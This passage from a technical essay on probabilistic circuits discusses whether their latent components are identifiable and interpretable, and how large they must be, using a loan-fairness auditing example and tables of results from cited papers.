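These results assume that the number of components is known and that the variables are independent within each one. They show that at most one such description exists, but the data may have come about in another way. The loan circuit has seven free numbers, and so does the table of eight probabilities. Any table close enough to this one also has an exact description with two profiles, even if the lender decided on the basis of group and income. A perfect fit to three columns is therefore no evidence for the profiles. With a fourth yes-or-no column, the model would have nine free numbers and the table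 15, so the model could fail to fit the data.

*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) applies generic identifiability to an unobserved attribute in a fairness problem. It claims that, when identifiability holds, the estimated parameters faithfully represent the process that generated the data. That is true only if the process belongs to the assumed family of models, which identifiability does not establish.

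### Deep and oversized circuits

Learned circuits often have more components than they need to fit the data. Suppose we allow the loan circuit three components. The ranks would have to add up to 8, but three yes-or-no variables can reach only 6. We could split P1 into its group 1 and group 0 members and leave P2 whole, or do the reverse, without changing any of the eight probabilities. LearnSPN is likely to make such splits, since it would divide even the loan circuit's own data into more than two clusters. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) excludes such cases by comparing a model only with alternatives that have no more hidden variables than it does, because redundant hidden variables trivially destroy uniqueness. Choosing a block size for speed doesn't ensure that a circuit has no redundant components.

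A sum node deep in a circuit may also cover too few variables. Suppose a node T covers only income and decision, and no other node uses its children. The rest of the circuit then depends only on T's output, so we could replace T with any other mixture that has the same joint distribution over the two variables. T's hidden variable is therefore generally as ambiguous as the one in the loan circuit without income, even if the full circuit has 500 other variables. This problem especially affects LearnSPN's tree-shaped circuits, where no two sum nodes share a child. In dense blocks, a replacement would have to preserve the distribution of every sum node that shares the children, which may restore uniqueness.

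A generic guarantee covers almost all parameter values, but a layout that forces some weights to be equal or zero might allow only values that the guarantee doesn't cover. Allman and colleagues consider this risk for mixtures with fixed component weights and prove that their result still holds. A layout such as the Monarch grid would need its own proof.

Allman and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of 2k + 1 consecutive observations generically determines the hidden states of a stationary hidden Markov model, up to relabelling, if the binomial coefficient C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) is at least r, where r is the number of hidden states and κ is the number of possible observations. A model with 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens satisfies this with k = 1, so the distribution of three consecutive tokens is generically enough. But the theorem assumes that the data come from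 a hidden Markov model and that the probabilities of all three-token sequences, of which there are about 127 trillion, are known exactly. The PyJuice model of this size was trained on eight million short sequences written by a language model that is not a hidden Markov model.

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models in which each yes-or-no variable responds to continuous hidden traits along a fixed type of curve, and the traits can have almost any distribution. They prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters. But under suitable conditions, the differences between settings that fit equally well shrink as the number of observed variables grows, faster than any inverse power of that number. By analogy, the hidden variable of a sum node near the root, with hundreds of variables in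 its scope, might be nearly determined even if it is not strictly identifiable. This is only a guess, because the theorem concerns a different kind of model, and the analogy doesn't apply to a node with only two variables in its scope. None of these papers proves a comparable result for deep circuits in general.

### Retraining and outside labels

An auditor can at least check whether retraining produces the same components. Their order is arbitrary, so the auditor first has to match components between runs, then compare how the two runs assign the same applicants. Comparing how well the runs fit the data can't replace this check. When Peharz and colleagues trained only the weights of their image circuits, every random start fitted the training data better than the weights of Poon and Domingos, but these likelihoods don't show whether the different starts led to the same hidden variables.

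Runs can also agree because they were initialized the same way. In latent variable distillation, Liu and colleagues used clusters from BERT, a neural language model, to initialize the hidden states of a hidden Markov model for Wikipedia text. Two circuits initialized from these clusters may well end up similar, but their similarity would be evidence about BERT's representations as much as about the text.

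The clusters were also separate for each of the 32 positions in a sequence, so state 5 at position 12 has no built-in connection to state 5 at position 13. Ordinary training on the text could then move the states away from their clusters, so better perplexity does not show that they kept their original meaning. For circuits in general, Liu and colleagues assign one hidden variable to all the nodes with a given scope. They avoid using one per sum node because its meaning would depend heavily on the circuit's structure and parameters, which would make outside labels for it extremely hard to find.

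Another check is to compare a hidden variable with a known class left out of training. If a lender's files record whether each applicant has a permanent job, the auditor could test whether those who do mostly fall under P1. Even if P1 and P2 were exactly the two job types, some members of each profile would look like members of the other. Assigning each applicant to the more probable component would therefore be wrong for 11.3 per cent of them, so the best possible agreement is about 89 per cent.

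The auditor should also measure how well income alone predicts job type. If income predicts it as well as the hidden variable does, "permanent job" is a poor name for P1, since "stable income" would fit equally well. With thousands of hidden states and dozens of possible labels, some will match by chance, so the auditor should choose the labels using one set of records and test them on another.

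## Turning a learned circuit into rules and pictures

Someone must propose a label for a hidden variable before an auditor can test the label. Researchers have looked for candidate labels inside learned circuits, mainly by drawing what individual nodes represent and rewriting product nodes as rules about named variables.

### Drawing a node

Every node computes a distribution over its scope, so a node can be visualised by its most probable combination of values. In their work on visualising sum-product networks, Vergari and colleagues took this idea from research on neural networks, where a unit is visualised by the input that makes its output largest. Finding that input requires many small adjustments and is not guaranteed to succeed. In a circuit, a max-product search below the node gives a combination directly, although it may not be the most probable one if the circuit is not deterministic.

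The portrait of P1 is an approved applicant from group 0 with a stable income, and the portrait of P2 differs in all three respects. P1's portrait matches only 58 per cent of the applicants P1 describes, and P2's matches only 39 per cent of those P2 describes. Portraits match a smaller share of records as variables are added. If a product node had 100 independent yes-or-no variables, each taking its more common value 90 per cent of the time, its portrait would match fewer than 3 in 100,000 of the records the node describes.

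Researchers also have to choose which nodes to draw. In neural networks, they usually choose by depth, because later layers tend to represent more complex features. Vergari and colleagues found that depth is a poor guide in circuits learned by a variant of LearnSPN. Nodes at the same depth can cover very different numbers of variables, and at least 80 per cent of the nodes in the circuits they plotted cover only one to three. They therefore grouped nodes by the number of variables each covers.

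Researchers made pictures of nine random nodes with small scopes, nine with medium scopes and nine with large scopes from each of three circuits, for letters, silhouettes and handwritten digits. Small scopes gave blobs of pixels, medium ones gave pieces of outline, and large ones gave whole shapes that resembled particular training images without copying them. The small and medium scopes often formed recognisable parts, even though the learning program had no information about which pixels were neighbours. But the digit circuit has 31,420 sum and product nodes, and its 27 pictures cover fewer than one in a thousand of them.

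In a further test, a simple linear classifier used the nodes' outputs to identify each image's class. The circuits had been trained without class labels. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, alongside the result for the best of several neural models of the time.

| Images | All sum and product nodes | Small scopes | Medium scopes | Large scopes | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
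| Rectangles | 97.7 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 93.9 | 96.6 |
| Convex shapes | 84.7 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| Letters | 89.9 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| Silhouettes | 66.6 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| Digits | 97.6 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.5 |

The small-scope nodes are the most numerous and the least useful, which supports grouping nodes by scope. The circuits did better than the neural models on most of the datasets, so their nodes carry information about the images. However, a human reader can't use thousands of unnamed outputs the way a classifier can.

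In *Visualizing Generative Sum-Product Networks on Image Reconstruction*, Geh draws the splits instead. At each product node, his program colours each child's pixels differently, so the picture shows which regions the circuit treats as independent. The program works down from the root and skips every branch whose scope falls below a chosen size. This never misses a larger scope, because a node's scope can't be larger than its parent's, but it leaves out the small scopes that make up most of a circuit like those of Vergari and colleagues.

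Geh applied the program to circuits that two methods had learned from the same photographs. One method, which clusters the variables, produced regions that matched eyes, noses, mouths and foreheads. The other, LearnSPN, produced scattered fragments, although its reconstructions of faces still looked human. An auditor who saw only the first set of pictures might conclude that faces divide naturally into features, when the division depends partly on the learning method.

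### From product nodes to rules

A coloured map of a loan record would reveal little, because its columns have no spatial arrangement as pixels do. *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Karanam, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) presents ExSPN, a program that turns product nodes into sentences. Each product node expresses a context-specific independence, but the context is a series of hidden choices, so ExSPN looks for a description of it in terms of recorded variables.

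1. It rewrites the circuit in a standard form with one variable per input node and weights that add up to 1. The new circuit can be quadratically larger.
2. It assigns each training record to one child of every sum node that the record reaches, using either the clusters from training or a max-product pass.
3. It removes the sum nodes and links each product node directly to the product nodes below, copying shared nodes so that the result is a tree. Each node in the tree lists the groups of variables that are independent there.
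4. For every link, it trains a small decision tree to predict which of the parent's records went to the child. The most informative variables become the label on the link. In the experiments, these decision trees asked at most two questions in a row.
5. It can then discard rules that cover few records or have inaccurate labels.

A label's precision is the share of its matching records that went to the node, and its recall is the share of the node's records that match it. In the experiments, a rule was kept only if every label it used had precision and recall of at least 0.7. The last column of the table below shows how many rules remained when ExSPN assigned the records after training instead of reusing the clusters.

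| Dataset | Product nodes | Rules before filtering | Rules kept | Average conditions per kept rule | Rules kept with later assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 342 | 342 | 23 | 6.22 | 32 |
| Adult | 263 | 263 | 19 | 7.37 | 12 |
| Abalone | 194 | 194 | 4 | 4.25 | 8 |
| NLTCS | 74 | 74 | 19 | 6.32 | 19 |
| MSNBC | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.12 | 8 |

ExSPN creates one rule per product node by construction, so the match between the second and third columns doesn't show whether the labels are accurate, although Karanam and colleagues present it as evidence of correctness. A person could read 23 rules in an afternoon, even with six conditions each, but the other 319 product nodes in the Plants circuit still affect every probability it computes. The rules that remain also depend on how ExSPN assigned the records.

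Copying shared nodes also limits the method to circuits that are close to trees. In a hidden Markov model, the states at each position share all their successors. With two states and 32 positions, the copied tree would have more than four billion branches at the bottom.

### When a rule passes the filter and is false

The loan circuit shows what can go wrong in the labelling step. Max-product divides the applicants into the same two clusters as in the LearnSPN example, where P1 contains everyone with at least two of its three typical features. A decision tree that weights the two components equally splits first on the lender's decision, so P1 is labelled "approved" (precision 0.91, recall 0.82) and P2 is labelled "refused" (precision 0.74, recall 0.87). These scores are high enough for both labels to pass the filter.

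The rule for P1 is then that group and income are independent among approved applicants. This is false in the circuit's own distribution, where 86 per cent of approved applicants in group 0 have a stable income, compared with 68 per cent in group 1. Among refused applicants, the figures are 60 and 36 per cent. Group and income are exactly independent within P1, but the rule fails because "approved" describes P1 only approximately.

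Errors can also build up along a branch. If a rule combines three labels, each with a precision of 0.7 among the records that reached it, the whole description could have a precision of only about 0.34. Each rule implies that certain conditional probabilities are equal, and an auditor who has the circuit can check this with a few passes through it. ExSPN's rules are therefore more useful as hypotheses to test than as findings.

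Karanam and colleagues also tested ExSPN on records generated from three small Bayesian networks, where the true independences are known. They counted a rule as right if it agreed with the network on at least 80 per cent of the records in its context. ExSPN got 10 of 12 rules right for the Earthquake network, 10 of 12 for Cancer and 22 of 25 for Asia.

In the Earthquake network, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, after which two neighbours, John and Mary, may call. Both wrong rules are claims that burglary and earthquake are independent, one when the alarm sounds and the other when it does not. To see why the first is false, suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on 1 per cent of days, independently, and that the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them happens. Once it sounds, the chance of a burglary is about 50 per cent. If we then learn that there was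 an earthquake, that explains the alarm, and the chance of a burglary drops back to 1 per cent. When the alarm is silent, the link is often much weaker, and in this simplified example it disappears because silence rules out both causes.

The twelve Earthquake rules amount to the claim that the other four variables are all independent of one another, whether or not the alarm sounds. Four variables make six pairs, and five of those pairs are independent in both cases, so 10 of the 12 rules are correct. The exception is burglary and earthquake, the two causes of the alarm. The Cancer errors also involve two causes of the same effect, pollution and smoking, as does one of the three Asia errors. Someone auditing a lender would often run into this problem, since any two reasons for refusal become linked among refused applicants.

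These scores don't separate ExSPN's mistakes from the circuit's. The rule may lack the link between burglary and earthquake because LearnSPN failed to detect it, in which case the rule accurately describes a flawed circuit, or because the label omits a link that the circuit contains. Querying the circuit for the chance of a burglary, with and without an earthquake, would show which is true.

The method's one real application used records from a study of first pregnancies, with eight variables including gestational diabetes. The method found that body mass index is independent of the other variables in women without gestational diabetes, but depends on age, race and education in women with it. One clinician, David Haas, who is also a co-author of the paper, validated these independences, but the paper doesn't describe how he checked them.

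### Pruning the links

Rules and pictures would be easier to produce from a smaller circuit, and many large circuits contain links that have little effect. In *Sparse Probabilistic Circuits via Pruning and Growing*, Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck (2022) found that 95 per cent of the 2.18 million weights in a circuit for handwritten digits were close to zero.

Even a large weight hardly matters if records rarely reach its sum node, so Dang and colleagues score each link by its flow, the probability that the hidden choices behind a record passed through that link. For an approved applicant from group 1 with a stable income, the flow from the root to P1 is the 0.837 computed earlier. Their program adds up the flows over the training records and deletes the links with the smallest totals. On various circuits, it removed 80 to 98 per cent of the weights while the likelihood fell by at most 1 per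 cent.

That reduction greatly helps a computer but does not necessarily make the circuit readable. The text model with 222.6 million weights would still have about 4.5 million after losing 98 per cent of them, and reading those at one per second would take about 52 days without a break. Dang and colleagues alternate pruning with a step that copies every node and roughly quadruples the circuit's size, because their aim is to fit the data better rather than to make the circuit readable.

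Pruning also carries a risk for audits of small groups. If F is the total flow through the deleted links for one record, and F is below 1, that record's log-probability falls by at most −ln(1 − F). This bound is close to F when F is small, so deleting the links with the least flow works well on average. *REASON* (2026), a hardware design that uses the same pruning for speed, treats the average flow as a guaranteed limit on the loss, but it is only an approximation. In the loan circuit, a refused applicant from group 1 without a stable income has a flow of 0.985 through P2. Deleting P2 and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 would lower this applicant's probability from 0.159 to 0.004, a loss of 3.7 on the log scale.

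Suppose a group that makes up 0.02 per cent of the records, like the one in the worst COMPAS pattern, depended on a single link in this way. Deleting the link would lower the average log-likelihood by less than 0.001, but it could completely change the model's answers about that group. An auditor who reads a pruned circuit should therefore run the fairness queries on the original circuit.

### Circuits over named concepts

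We could also build the circuit from parts that already have names, so that we don't have to search for them. Chen, Yu and colleagues do this for images in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025). A neural network first estimates the probabilities of named attributes, such as a traffic sign's colour, shape, symbol and text. A circuit over the attributes and the class then gives the probability of each class for every combination of attribute values, and the model averages these probabilities, weighted by the neural network's estimates.

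LearnSPN can build the circuit from labelled examples, or a person can build it by hand from rules. In the hand-built version, each product node is one rule, such as "a red, circular sign with a slash means no entry", and its weight is the rule's frequency in the data. The root's hidden variable is the choice of rule, so its meaning is known in advance. The table shows the percentage of images that each version classified correctly.

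| Images | Learned circuit | Hand-built circuit | Neural network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits to add | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Traffic signs | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Celebrity faces | 33.7 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| Animals | 87.3 | 68.5 | 93.4 |

Using readable rules did not reduce accuracy on signs, which people designed to follow rules, but reduced it greatly on animals. The hand-built version classified 23.5 per cent of the animals correctly at first, and reached 68.5 per cent only after a final round of training that adjusted the neural network and the circuit together. This extra training may also make the names less reliable, because it moves the weights away from the rules' frequencies and rewards the network for identifying the right animal, not the right attributes.

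Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute network remains a black box and might, for example, use a photograph's background instead of the attribute it should detect. They also warn that LearnSPN may produce too many nodes. A lender whose data columns already have names would not need the attribute network and could read a hand-built circuit from top to bottom, though the circuit would describe the lender's decisions only as well as the rules do.

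### Large circuits and human readers

The largest circuit ExSPN handled in these experiments had 342 product nodes, and the digit circuit of Vergari and colleagues had about 199,000 nodes in total. For much larger circuits, *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) measures how the hidden states behave as a group. Shao and Liu trained hidden Chow–Liu trees on small photographs, with up to 2,048 states per hidden variable. A dense block between two variables of that size has 4.2 million weights.

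They compute two entropies for each hidden variable. Usage entropy is high when the records as a whole spread evenly over the states, and flow entropy is low when each record clearly belongs to a few states. The states distinguish between records only if usage entropy is high and flow entropy is low. For the loan circuit's own distribution, the root has a usage entropy of 0.97 bits, out of a maximum of 1, and a flow entropy of 0.42 bits. The difference, about 0.55 bits, is the amount of information an applicant's data give about the choice between P1 and P2.

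Shao and Liu also measured how much information the circuit transfers between the two sets of pixels that a hidden variable connects. A variable with 2,048 states can transfer at most 11 bits, but the average was 3.62. Thirteen equally common states could carry that much if each were recognisable from either side. Merging the 2,048 states into thirteen could still lose information, because some of them may distinguish patterns within one set of pixels. The two sets share at least 8.37 bits by a neural network's estimate, so the circuit was missing real structure as well as using its states inefficiently. An auditor can learn from such measurements that most of the states add little to the link between the two sets, but not what any of them represents.

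A brief search of preprints found no node-by-node reading of a circuit with millions of nodes, and no user study of whether people can read circuits of any size, though either may exist. Vergari and colleagues judged their own pictures, as did Geh. Chen and colleagues scored their explanations automatically, for instance by how often the attributes that contributed most to a correct prediction matched the image's true attributes.

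Researchers could run a simple user study by giving one group of auditors the filtered rules and another a tool for querying the circuit, then asking both the same questions about applicants. In the loan example, a useful question would be whether approved applicants from the two applicant groups are equally likely to have a stable income, because anyone who relies on the ExSPN rule will say yes.

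## Judging whether a smaller circuit could exist

An auditor who has pruned a circuit and still has millions of links to read may suspect that a few hundred would be enough. Nobody can try every smaller circuit, but a proof can sometimes show that no smaller circuit of a given kind would work.

Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, use "expressive efficiency" to mean how compactly a class of models can represent distributions. They measure it by the size of the smallest circuit in the class that represents a given distribution. Any distribution over yes-or-no variables has a circuit, because a sum node can have one child for each row of the probability table. Researchers therefore ask how the smallest size grows with the number of variables, n. They consider growth like n² or n³ small and growth like 2ⁿ impractical.

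### Rank and the choice of vtree

Suppose a lender stores twenty yes-or-no answers twice, once from the application form (the string x) and once from a copy (the string y). The two strings always match, and all 2²⁰ possible values are equally common.

We first consider a circuit whose vtree puts all of x on one side of the root and all of y on the other. Each product node at the top multiplies a function of x by a function of y, and the root adds the results. We can arrange the probabilities in a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others as weighted sums. A single product f(x)·h(y) gives a table of rank 1, because its rows are all multiples of one row. Adding N such tables gives a table of rank at most N. In the lender's table, each row has its only non-zero entry in a different column, so no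 row is a weighted sum of the others and the rank is 2²⁰. The circuit therefore needs at least 1,048,576 product nodes.

A vtree that pairs each answer with its own copy avoids all this. One sum node handles each pair:

0.5·[xᵢ=0]·[yᵢ=0] + 0.5·[xᵢ=1]·[yᵢ=1]

Multiplying twenty of these gives the whole distribution with 140 links, and a reader can easily see the rule. Vtrees whose top split separates only some of the pairs give circuits of intermediate size, because each separated pair doubles the minimum number of product nodes. Separating ten pairs requires at least 1,024. A circuit's size can therefore depend more on its vtree than on the records.

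The same test shows that the loan circuit can't lose a product node. The table with group on one side and income and decision on the other has two rows, which are not multiples of each other because group is not independent of the rest. The rank is therefore 2, which matches the circuit's two product nodes.

An auditor could try this on a large learned circuit by picking 500 settings of the variables on each side of the top split, querying all 250,000 combinations and computing the rank of the resulting table, which is a lower bound on the rank of the full table. But tiny irregularities in the learned weights can make almost any table full rank, so a useful bound has to tolerate errors. Martens and Medabalimi give such a bound for the equality example. Even if the probabilities of matching pairs differ by up to a factor of two, and up to a quarter of the total probability falls on pairs that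 don't match, the rank is still at least 2²⁰/12. The badly arranged circuit therefore needs at least 87,382 product nodes even to get the distribution roughly right.

### Depth and sharing

In a flat mixture of independent profiles, like the loan circuit, every product node splits all the variables apart at once. The equality example needs over a million profiles in this form, whatever the vtree. Adding one more layer of sums and products reduces the circuit to 140 links.

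Olivier Delalleau and Yoshua Bengio proved the first results of this kind in 2011. They found a function that a circuit with a depth of about log n can compute with a size proportional to n, while a circuit with only one layer of products needs a size of about 2^√n. Martens and Medabalimi gave a shorter proof using the equality example, then showed that for any fixed number of product layers, some function has a small circuit with one more layer but none of polynomial size without it. The advantage of adding layers eventually ends, because any circuit of size s has an equivalent with a depth of about log n × log s and a size of at most about s³.

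Flattening a deep circuit into a list of profiles may produce a list exponentially longer than the circuit.

Sharing sub-circuits can also make a circuit smaller. Some functions have a circuit of size about n^(4/3) when nodes may have several parents, but no tree-shaped circuit of polynomial size. LearnSPN builds trees, so its circuits may be large partly because they repeat the same sub-circuit in many places.

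### The price of determinism and of a single vtree

In *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, De Colnet and Mengel (2021) examine how much larger a circuit may need to be to satisfy each structural property. For circuits with non-negative weights, they replace every sum with "or", every product with "and", and every non-zero number with 1. This gives a logical circuit of the same size that accepts exactly the records with non-zero probability. Lower bounds that others had proved for logical circuits therefore also apply to these circuits, without any assumption such as P ≠ NP. They find that making a decomposable circuit deterministic can take exponentially many nodes.

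The standard example for determinism is Martin Sauerhoff's function on an n × n grid of zeros and ones. A grid passes the row test if an odd number of its rows have a number of ones divisible by 3. The column test is the same, but for columns. A grid has non-zero probability if it passes either test. A decomposable circuit needs one branch that processes the grid by rows and another that processes it by columns, with about n² links in total. But many grids pass both tests, which makes both branches non-zero. A deterministic circuit must prevent this overlap, which takes a number of nodes exponential in n.

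Leland and Choi (2025) report in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that a deterministic, decomposable circuit would still be exponentially large even if some error were allowed. That error can be just under 1/16 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

Requiring a circuit to follow one vtree can also make it much larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that some functions have a small decomposable circuit but no small structured-decomposable one, and a variant of the lender's copies shows why. Suppose the form has 90 answers, the copy may list them starting from any of the 90 positions, and a further variable W records the starting position. A decomposable circuit can have one branch per starting position, each with its own pairing, for about 57,000 links in all. A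 structured-decomposable circuit has to use the same vtree for every branch. At some point that vtree separates between a third and two thirds of the 180 answers from the rest. Any such separation splits an average of at least 40 pairs across the 90 starting positions, so it splits at least 40 for some position. By the rank argument, the circuit needs at least 2⁴⁰ nodes, about 1.1 trillion.

### Easy marginals without a small circuit

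Poon and Domingos observed that essentially every known model with tractable marginals could be viewed as a sum-product network, and speculated that this might hold for every distribution with tractable marginals. Martens and Medabalimi found a counterexample in graph theory.

Suppose there are m points, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible connection between two of them. A record is allowed if the connections marked yes form a spanning tree, which joins all the points without making a loop. All allowed records are equally likely. Three points have three spanning trees, since any two of the three connections form one. In general, m points have m^(m−2) spanning trees.

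Marginals are easy to compute because a determinant counts spanning trees. We make a table with a row and a column for each point, put each point's number of possible connections on the diagonal and −1 for each pair that can be connected, then remove one row and the matching column. For three points with every connection possible, this leaves 2s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere, so the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and there are 3 spanning trees. If we know whether some connections are present, we delete the absent ones, merge the ends of the present ones and count again.

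To show that circuits do badly on spanning trees, Martens and Medabalimi write a circuit of size s as a sum of at most s² products g·h. In each product, g depends on between a third and two thirds of the connections, called red, and h depends on the rest, called blue. No product is negative, so the products cannot cancel each other, and each must be zero on every record that is not a spanning tree.

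Three points may be joined by two red connections and one blue one. If g were non-zero on some record with both red connections, and h on some record with the blue one, the two halves would combine into a record that contains a loop and has positive probability. Spanning trees have no loops, so either g is zero on every record with both red connections or h is zero on every record with the blue one. At least m³/60 triangles have both colours, and each imposes a similar restriction. Together, these restrictions limit each term to an exponentially small share of the spanning trees, so the sum needs exponentially many terms.

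The proof needs no unproven assumption, but the lower bound it gives is tiny. For m points, the circuit must have more than 2^(m/30,240) nodes. With 30,240 points, and so 457 million variables, that means more than two nodes. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would greatly improve the constant. As it stands, the theorem shows that circuits for spanning trees must eventually grow exponentially, but it gives no useful bound for circuits that would fit in a computer.

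Determinants involve subtraction, and the known small circuits for them include intermediate steps that break decomposability. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) considers a broader class of circuits that allows both, requiring only that the final polynomial contain no variable raised to a power above one. This class covers the known models with tractable marginals but still leaves some functions out.

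Their argument starts from an extra ability that all these circuits have, which is to sort records by their number of ones. In the loan circuit, let the input nodes for income and decision output a polynomial in a symbol t, with t marking each 1, and set those for group to 1. P1 becomes (0.1 + 0.9t)(0.2 + 0.8t), P2 becomes (0.7 + 0.3t)(0.8 + 0.2t), and the root outputs

0.236 + 0.308t + 0.456t²

23.6 per cent of applicants have neither a stable income nor an approval, 30.8 per cent have exactly one of the two, and 45.6 per cent have both. An auditor can use the same calculation to find the share of applicants with exactly two of a given set of risk flags, without the structured decomposability that multiplying two circuits requires.

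Broadrick and colleagues then construct a function for which marginals are easy and this sorting is hard. It outputs 1 if a record satisfies a collection of parity rules, each requiring an odd number of ones in a small set of variables, and 0 otherwise. To compute a marginal, we fix the known values and solve the remaining rules as linear equations in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. With u unknowns and r independent, consistent equations, there are 2^(u−r) solutions. But counting only the solutions with a given number of ones is #P-hard. Extra variables can switch individual rules on and off, so this one function contains all the hard cases.

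If a program could write out a small circuit for the function in polynomial time, a #P-hard problem would therefore be solvable in polynomial time. No program can do this, assuming that #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, which would follow from P ≠ NP. Small circuits that no polynomial-time program can produce might still exist.

### Finding an approximation

An auditor who cannot get a small exact circuit might accept a small approximate one. Leland and Choi show that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can always produce such a circuit from a compact description.

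Any logical formula can be turned into a uniform distribution over records. Each solution becomes a record with an extra variable Y set to 1, and one more record has Y=0 and every other variable set to 1. If the formula has no solution, the probability of Y=1 is 0. If it has k solutions, the probability is k/(k + 1), which is at least one half. Any model within a total variation distance of 1/4 gives Y=1 a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so a single marginal query would be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution. The argument applies to every kind of model with tractable marginals, not only circuits.

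Leland and Choi's theorem is less discouraging for an auditor than it may look, because the hard task is translating an arbitrary formula. An auditor starts from a circuit whose marginals are already easy to compute, and the theorem leaves open how hard it is to shrink such a circuit.

In practice, a close approximation can be useless for a particular question. Leland and Choi prove that a small total variation distance between two models does not bound the ratio between their answers, so, as with pruning, the answers about a small group can change completely.

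### Subtracting and squaring

Negative weights can shorten a circuit, but they change what its sum nodes mean. Suppose applicants may own a home, rent one or do neither, but never both, and the three possibilities are equally likely. One formula for this is

4/3·A − 1/3·B

where A gives each of the four combinations of "owns" and "rents" a probability of 1/4, and B puts all its probability on doing both. The result is 1/3 for each possible combination and 0 for the impossible one. With twenty flags that are never all set, and all other combinations equally likely, two such terms are still enough. An ordinary mixture of independent profiles needs twenty, because each profile has to fix some flag at 0, and the record with only flag i unset needs a profile that fixes flag i.

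The probabilities are right, but B's share of the applicants would be minus one third. The root no longer represents a hidden choice, so we can't draw an artificial applicant by picking one of its children at random. We can still partly interpret a single sum node. *Learning Negative Mixture Models by Tensor Decompositions* (2014) points out that any mixture with negative weights is a weighted difference of two ordinary mixtures, so we can describe the formula as "everyone in A, with B taken out". In a deep circuit, however, a reader would have to keep track of many nested subtractions.

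Negative weights can also produce negative probabilities, and ruling these out is hard. For example, a constant minus the maximum-cut circuit is never negative exactly when no division of the graph cuts more than a certain number of edges.

Lorenzo Loconte and others proposed a way around this in 2024, which is to let the circuit output any real number and square the result. Wang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, compare these squared circuits with ordinary ones. Squaring creates a term for every pair of components. If a is 1 on all four combinations of "owns" and "rents", and b is 1 only on doing both, then

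(a − b)² = a·a − a·b − b·a + b·b

After rescaling, the four terms have shares of 4/3, −1/3, −1/3 and 1/3. The extra terms make the circuit slower to evaluate as well as harder to read. *3D Student Splatting and Scooping* (2025), which presents a method for rendering three-dimensional scenes, tried squared mixtures and rejected them because the pairwise terms made evaluation much slower. Exact marginals also require multiplying the circuit by itself, so the circuit has to be structured-decomposable, and the product can be as large as the square of the original circuit's size.

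In return, the circuit can be exponentially smaller, as Loconte and others proved. For example, a record might consist of two lists of 100 flags, with probability proportional to (1 − k)², where k is the number of flags set in both lists. With a vtree that separates the lists, the circuit needs 101 products before squaring, one for the constant and one for each flag, and at most 10,201 afterwards. With non-negative weights and the same vtree, each term must be zero wherever exactly one flag is set in both lists. Such a term can cover at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 3¹⁰⁰ pairs of lists that have no flag in common, so the circuit needs at least 1.5¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. For this function, an ordinary circuit could also be small if its vtree paired up the flags, because it could then keep a running count of k. The theorem of Loconte and others concerns functions for which no vtree helps.

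Squaring can also make the smallest possible circuit exponentially larger. Wang and Van den Broeck take a distribution in which a record's probability is proportional to one plus the binary number its digits spell. An ordinary circuit needs one term for each digit and one for the constant. A squared circuit has to compute the square root of that sum, and no square root of a prime is a weighted sum of the square roots of other primes with rational weights. The table of roots therefore has an exponentially large rank. Squaring makes no difference in the equality example, because any square root of that table still has one non-zero entry in each row and column.

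Wang and Van den Broeck combine the two kinds in Inception PCs, which sum over some hidden choices before squaring and others afterwards. Only the choices summed after squaring have ordinary non-negative probabilities, so an auditor can still read those as a mixture.

Negative weights cannot shrink deterministic circuits, whose hidden choices are the easiest to read. As de Colnet and Mengel note, at most one term in each sum is non-zero for any record, so a negative term would have nothing to cancel and every term must already be non-negative.

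### Short circuits and real data

A circuit's size is a poor guide to its readability. The spanning-tree distribution gives equal probability to every set of connections that joins all the points without a loop. That sentence describes it completely, but its circuits grow exponentially with the number of points. Small circuits can also mislead. The three accounts of group and decision given earlier disagree about whether the lender responds to a hidden quality, yet each has two components. One component could not reproduce the link between group and decision, so all three are as small as a mixture can be, and an auditor could not choose between them by finding the smallest circuit.

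The lower bounds also don't show that real data need large circuits. Researchers chose parity rules, Sauerhoff's grids and spanning trees because they could prove theorems about them, and Martens and Medabalimi themselves ask whether the "natural" distributions that people want to model differ in character.

Zhao and colleagues tested one of the gaps in practice. They joined several structured-decomposable circuits with different vtrees under one sum node and compared this mixture with the best single-vtree circuit. The mixture is decomposable but no longer structured-decomposable. The table gives the loss per token on test data, where lower is better.

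| Data | Best single vtree | Best mixture of vtrees |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences with two kinds of dependency | 6.219 | 5.431 |
| Questions about air travel | 6.975 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text | 6.527 | 6.527 |

The mixture helped a great deal on data designed to need it but did not help on the Penn Treebank. The extra freedom may not be useful for modelling ordinary English, or training may have failed to exploit it. Zhao and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but the experiment can't show which is correct.

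For a particular lender's circuit, the auditor's best option is to ask the developer to retrain at several smaller sizes and with several vtrees, then compare the fit and the fairness answers on the same records. If a circuit of a few hundred nodes does as well, the large one was unnecessary. If none does, the training method may still have missed a good small circuit.

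## Checking whether two circuits are the same

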